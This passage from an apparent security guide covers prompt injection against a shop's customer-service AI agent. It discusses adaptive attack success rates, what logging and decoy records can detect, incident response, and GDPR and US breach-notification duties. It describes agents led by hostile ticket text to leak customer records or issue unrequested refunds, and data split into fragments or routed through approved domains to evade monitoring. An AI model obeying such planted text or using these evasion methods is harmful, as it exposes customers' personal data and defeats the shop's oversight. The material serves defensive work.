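Attackers can reword a ticket after each failure, but a fixed test set doesn't include those new attempts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to write new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and kept other tasks for testing. On those, the strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

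Newer results also show that defences can stop fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested with that attack would appear to work. An adaptive version succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The 50% comes from 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so it is not an average for ordinary use.

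The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be about 99%. The much lower result suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others, as in the airline tests described earlier.

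An automated attacker may find nothing because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method that makes models more resistant to injection, tested a program that improves its attacks by learning from partial successes. Against most of the models and defences, the program never had a success to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The shop should therefore try its automated attacker on a copy with the defences switched off, to confirm that it can succeed.

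People are still better than programs at finding attacks that work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. In one public competition, whose data CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. A shop is unlikely to match that scale, but it can give a few testers several days, let them see why each attack failed, and report how many attempts they made. It should also keep some attacks secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the defences to stop only the attacks in the test.

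### Why the logs look normal

Conventional monitoring flags failed logins, denied requests and unfamiliar programs. An export triggered by prompt injection produces none of these. The log shows that the usual agent used a valid credential to successfully call a function it uses every month.

To recognise misuse, the shop has to log more than the call itself. Each entry should include the requester and their exact request, the ticket and the account that opened it, the texts the agent had already read, the values in the call, every record returned and every recipient. Ordinary code should write these entries to a place the agent can't edit. The log will contain personal data, so few people should have access to it.

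| Signal | Possible innocent explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a record that doesn't belong to the ticket's customer | The customer wrote from an unfamiliar address | Fraud on the attacker's own order |
| An export or refund follows a request to summarise | The employee asked for it on another screen | Misuse after a vague request such as "deal with this ticket" |
| Several refunds go to one card or account | A family shares a card | Refunds spread over many cards |
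| The agent reads a decoy record | The monthly export includes every record | Theft of a few chosen records |

The second signal would catch the $80 refund that nobody requested, which passed all the shop's fixed rules. None of the four signals would catch a customer's false report of a broken parcel if an employee had asked the agent to settle the claim.

A decoy is a record for an invented customer, so no real ticket concerns it. If the shop adds 200 decoys to its 200,000 records, about one record in 1,000 is a decoy. An attacker who copies m records at random then has a chance of roughly 1 − 0.999ᵐ of reading at least one decoy, which is 1.5% for 15 records, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Decoys are therefore likely to detect someone copying the customer list, but not someone looking for one person's address. The shop should leave them out of the monthly export, or every export will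 raise an alarm. If each decoy also has a working email address that the shop uses nowhere else, a message to that address is strong evidence that the data has left the shop.

Checking outgoing requests one at a time can miss a leak. In half of the runs in *Silent Egress*, the planted text told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each one separately. Data reached the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% of runs where the agent sent the secret whole. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the others. The paper also reports 16% for the first three requests combined, which can't be right, because those three include the first. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a four-character fragment is harder to recognise than a whole key. The researchers recommend comparing requests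 across a whole session and limiting how many the agent can make.

They also compared ways of stopping the requests, with 30 runs for each. With a stern warning in the agent's instructions, data still got out in 20 runs, and marking the page as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved domains blocked every request, but the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list. The researchers warn that attackers can send data through an approved site that is compromised or redirects elsewhere. The shop also has to monitor its replies to tickets.

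### Responding to misuse

Suppose an alert shows that the agent has answered a ticket with other customers' addresses. The shop should first save the ticket and the logs, because someone may otherwise delete the hostile text while tidying up. It can then work through the following steps:

1. **Stop the tool.** Switch off customer search and replies at the gateway for every session. This takes effect at once and leaves employees able to work by hand.
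2. **Revoke the credential.** Cancel the agent's key and any tokens issued from it, since some tokens remain valid until they expire. If other programs share the service account, they will stop working too, which is another reason to give the agent its own credential.
3. **Find every session that read the same text.** Search for the ticket number, then for the text itself, and then for any card or address that it supplied. The agent may have copied the text into a note or its memory, where later sessions could read it.
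4. **Recover payments.** Cancel pending refunds, ask the payment company about reversing completed ones, and hold further refunds to the same destinations.
5. **Determine whose data left.** Work from the records that the tools returned and the contents of outgoing messages. The agent's own account of what it did is not evidence.

Actions the agent has already started can continue after the tool is turned off. That is why Meta cancelled outstanding password reset links the same day it disabled its recovery tool. The shop's equivalents are queued refunds, approved drafts and links to export files.

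The total in the last step depends on what the log records. The service account could access 200,000 customers' records. If the log lists every record returned, the shop may be able to show that the agent read 15 customers' records and sent out four. If it records only that a search took place, the shop may have to treat everyone the search could have returned as affected. If the log omits outgoing messages, the shop can't tell which four of the 15 customers' records were sent out.

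Before switching the tool back on, the shop should fix the fault, replay the original attack and several variations of it, and add them all to its test set.

### When the shop has to notify

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The duty does not apply if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A company that notifies later must explain the delay. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell those affected about the breach.

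Regulators generally consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly before that point, but it has to start the investigation promptly. Suppose a decoy alert arrives at 9 am on Monday, and by 3 pm an employee has found other customers' addresses in replies to a hostile ticket. The 72 hours start by 3 pm at the latest, so they end by 3 pm on Thursday. The shop can send what it knows by then and add details later, including the final count.

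Late discovery postpones this deadline. According to Meta's filings, the company discovered its breach 44 days after it began. But under the GDPR, companies are also expected to have measures that detect breaches quickly, so a shop with poor logs could face criticism for failing to notice one.

The type of misuse determines whether the duty applies. Sending the customer list to a stranger is a breach. Damaging data is also a breach, even if the data never leaves the system, as in TrendAI's test, where an agent encrypted a table of email addresses. A $90 refund to an attacker's own card costs the shop money but would not normally be a personal data breach if it exposed nobody's information. An export call would not be one either if a policy check blocked the call before it read any records.

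The EU may loosen its breach notification rules. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches. EU governments agreed their own position in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that this position includes the 96-hour deadline and would require notification only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. Negotiations will begin only once the Parliament has agreed its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law takes effect, the shop should plan for the 72-hour deadline.

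In the United States, each state has its own notification law, so one incident can require many filings, such as Meta's in Nebraska and Maine. Meta wrote to Nebraska five days after discovering the misuse, before it had notified the users or established what the outsiders had viewed. A shop with customers across the country would need to know how many customers were affected and which state each one lives in.
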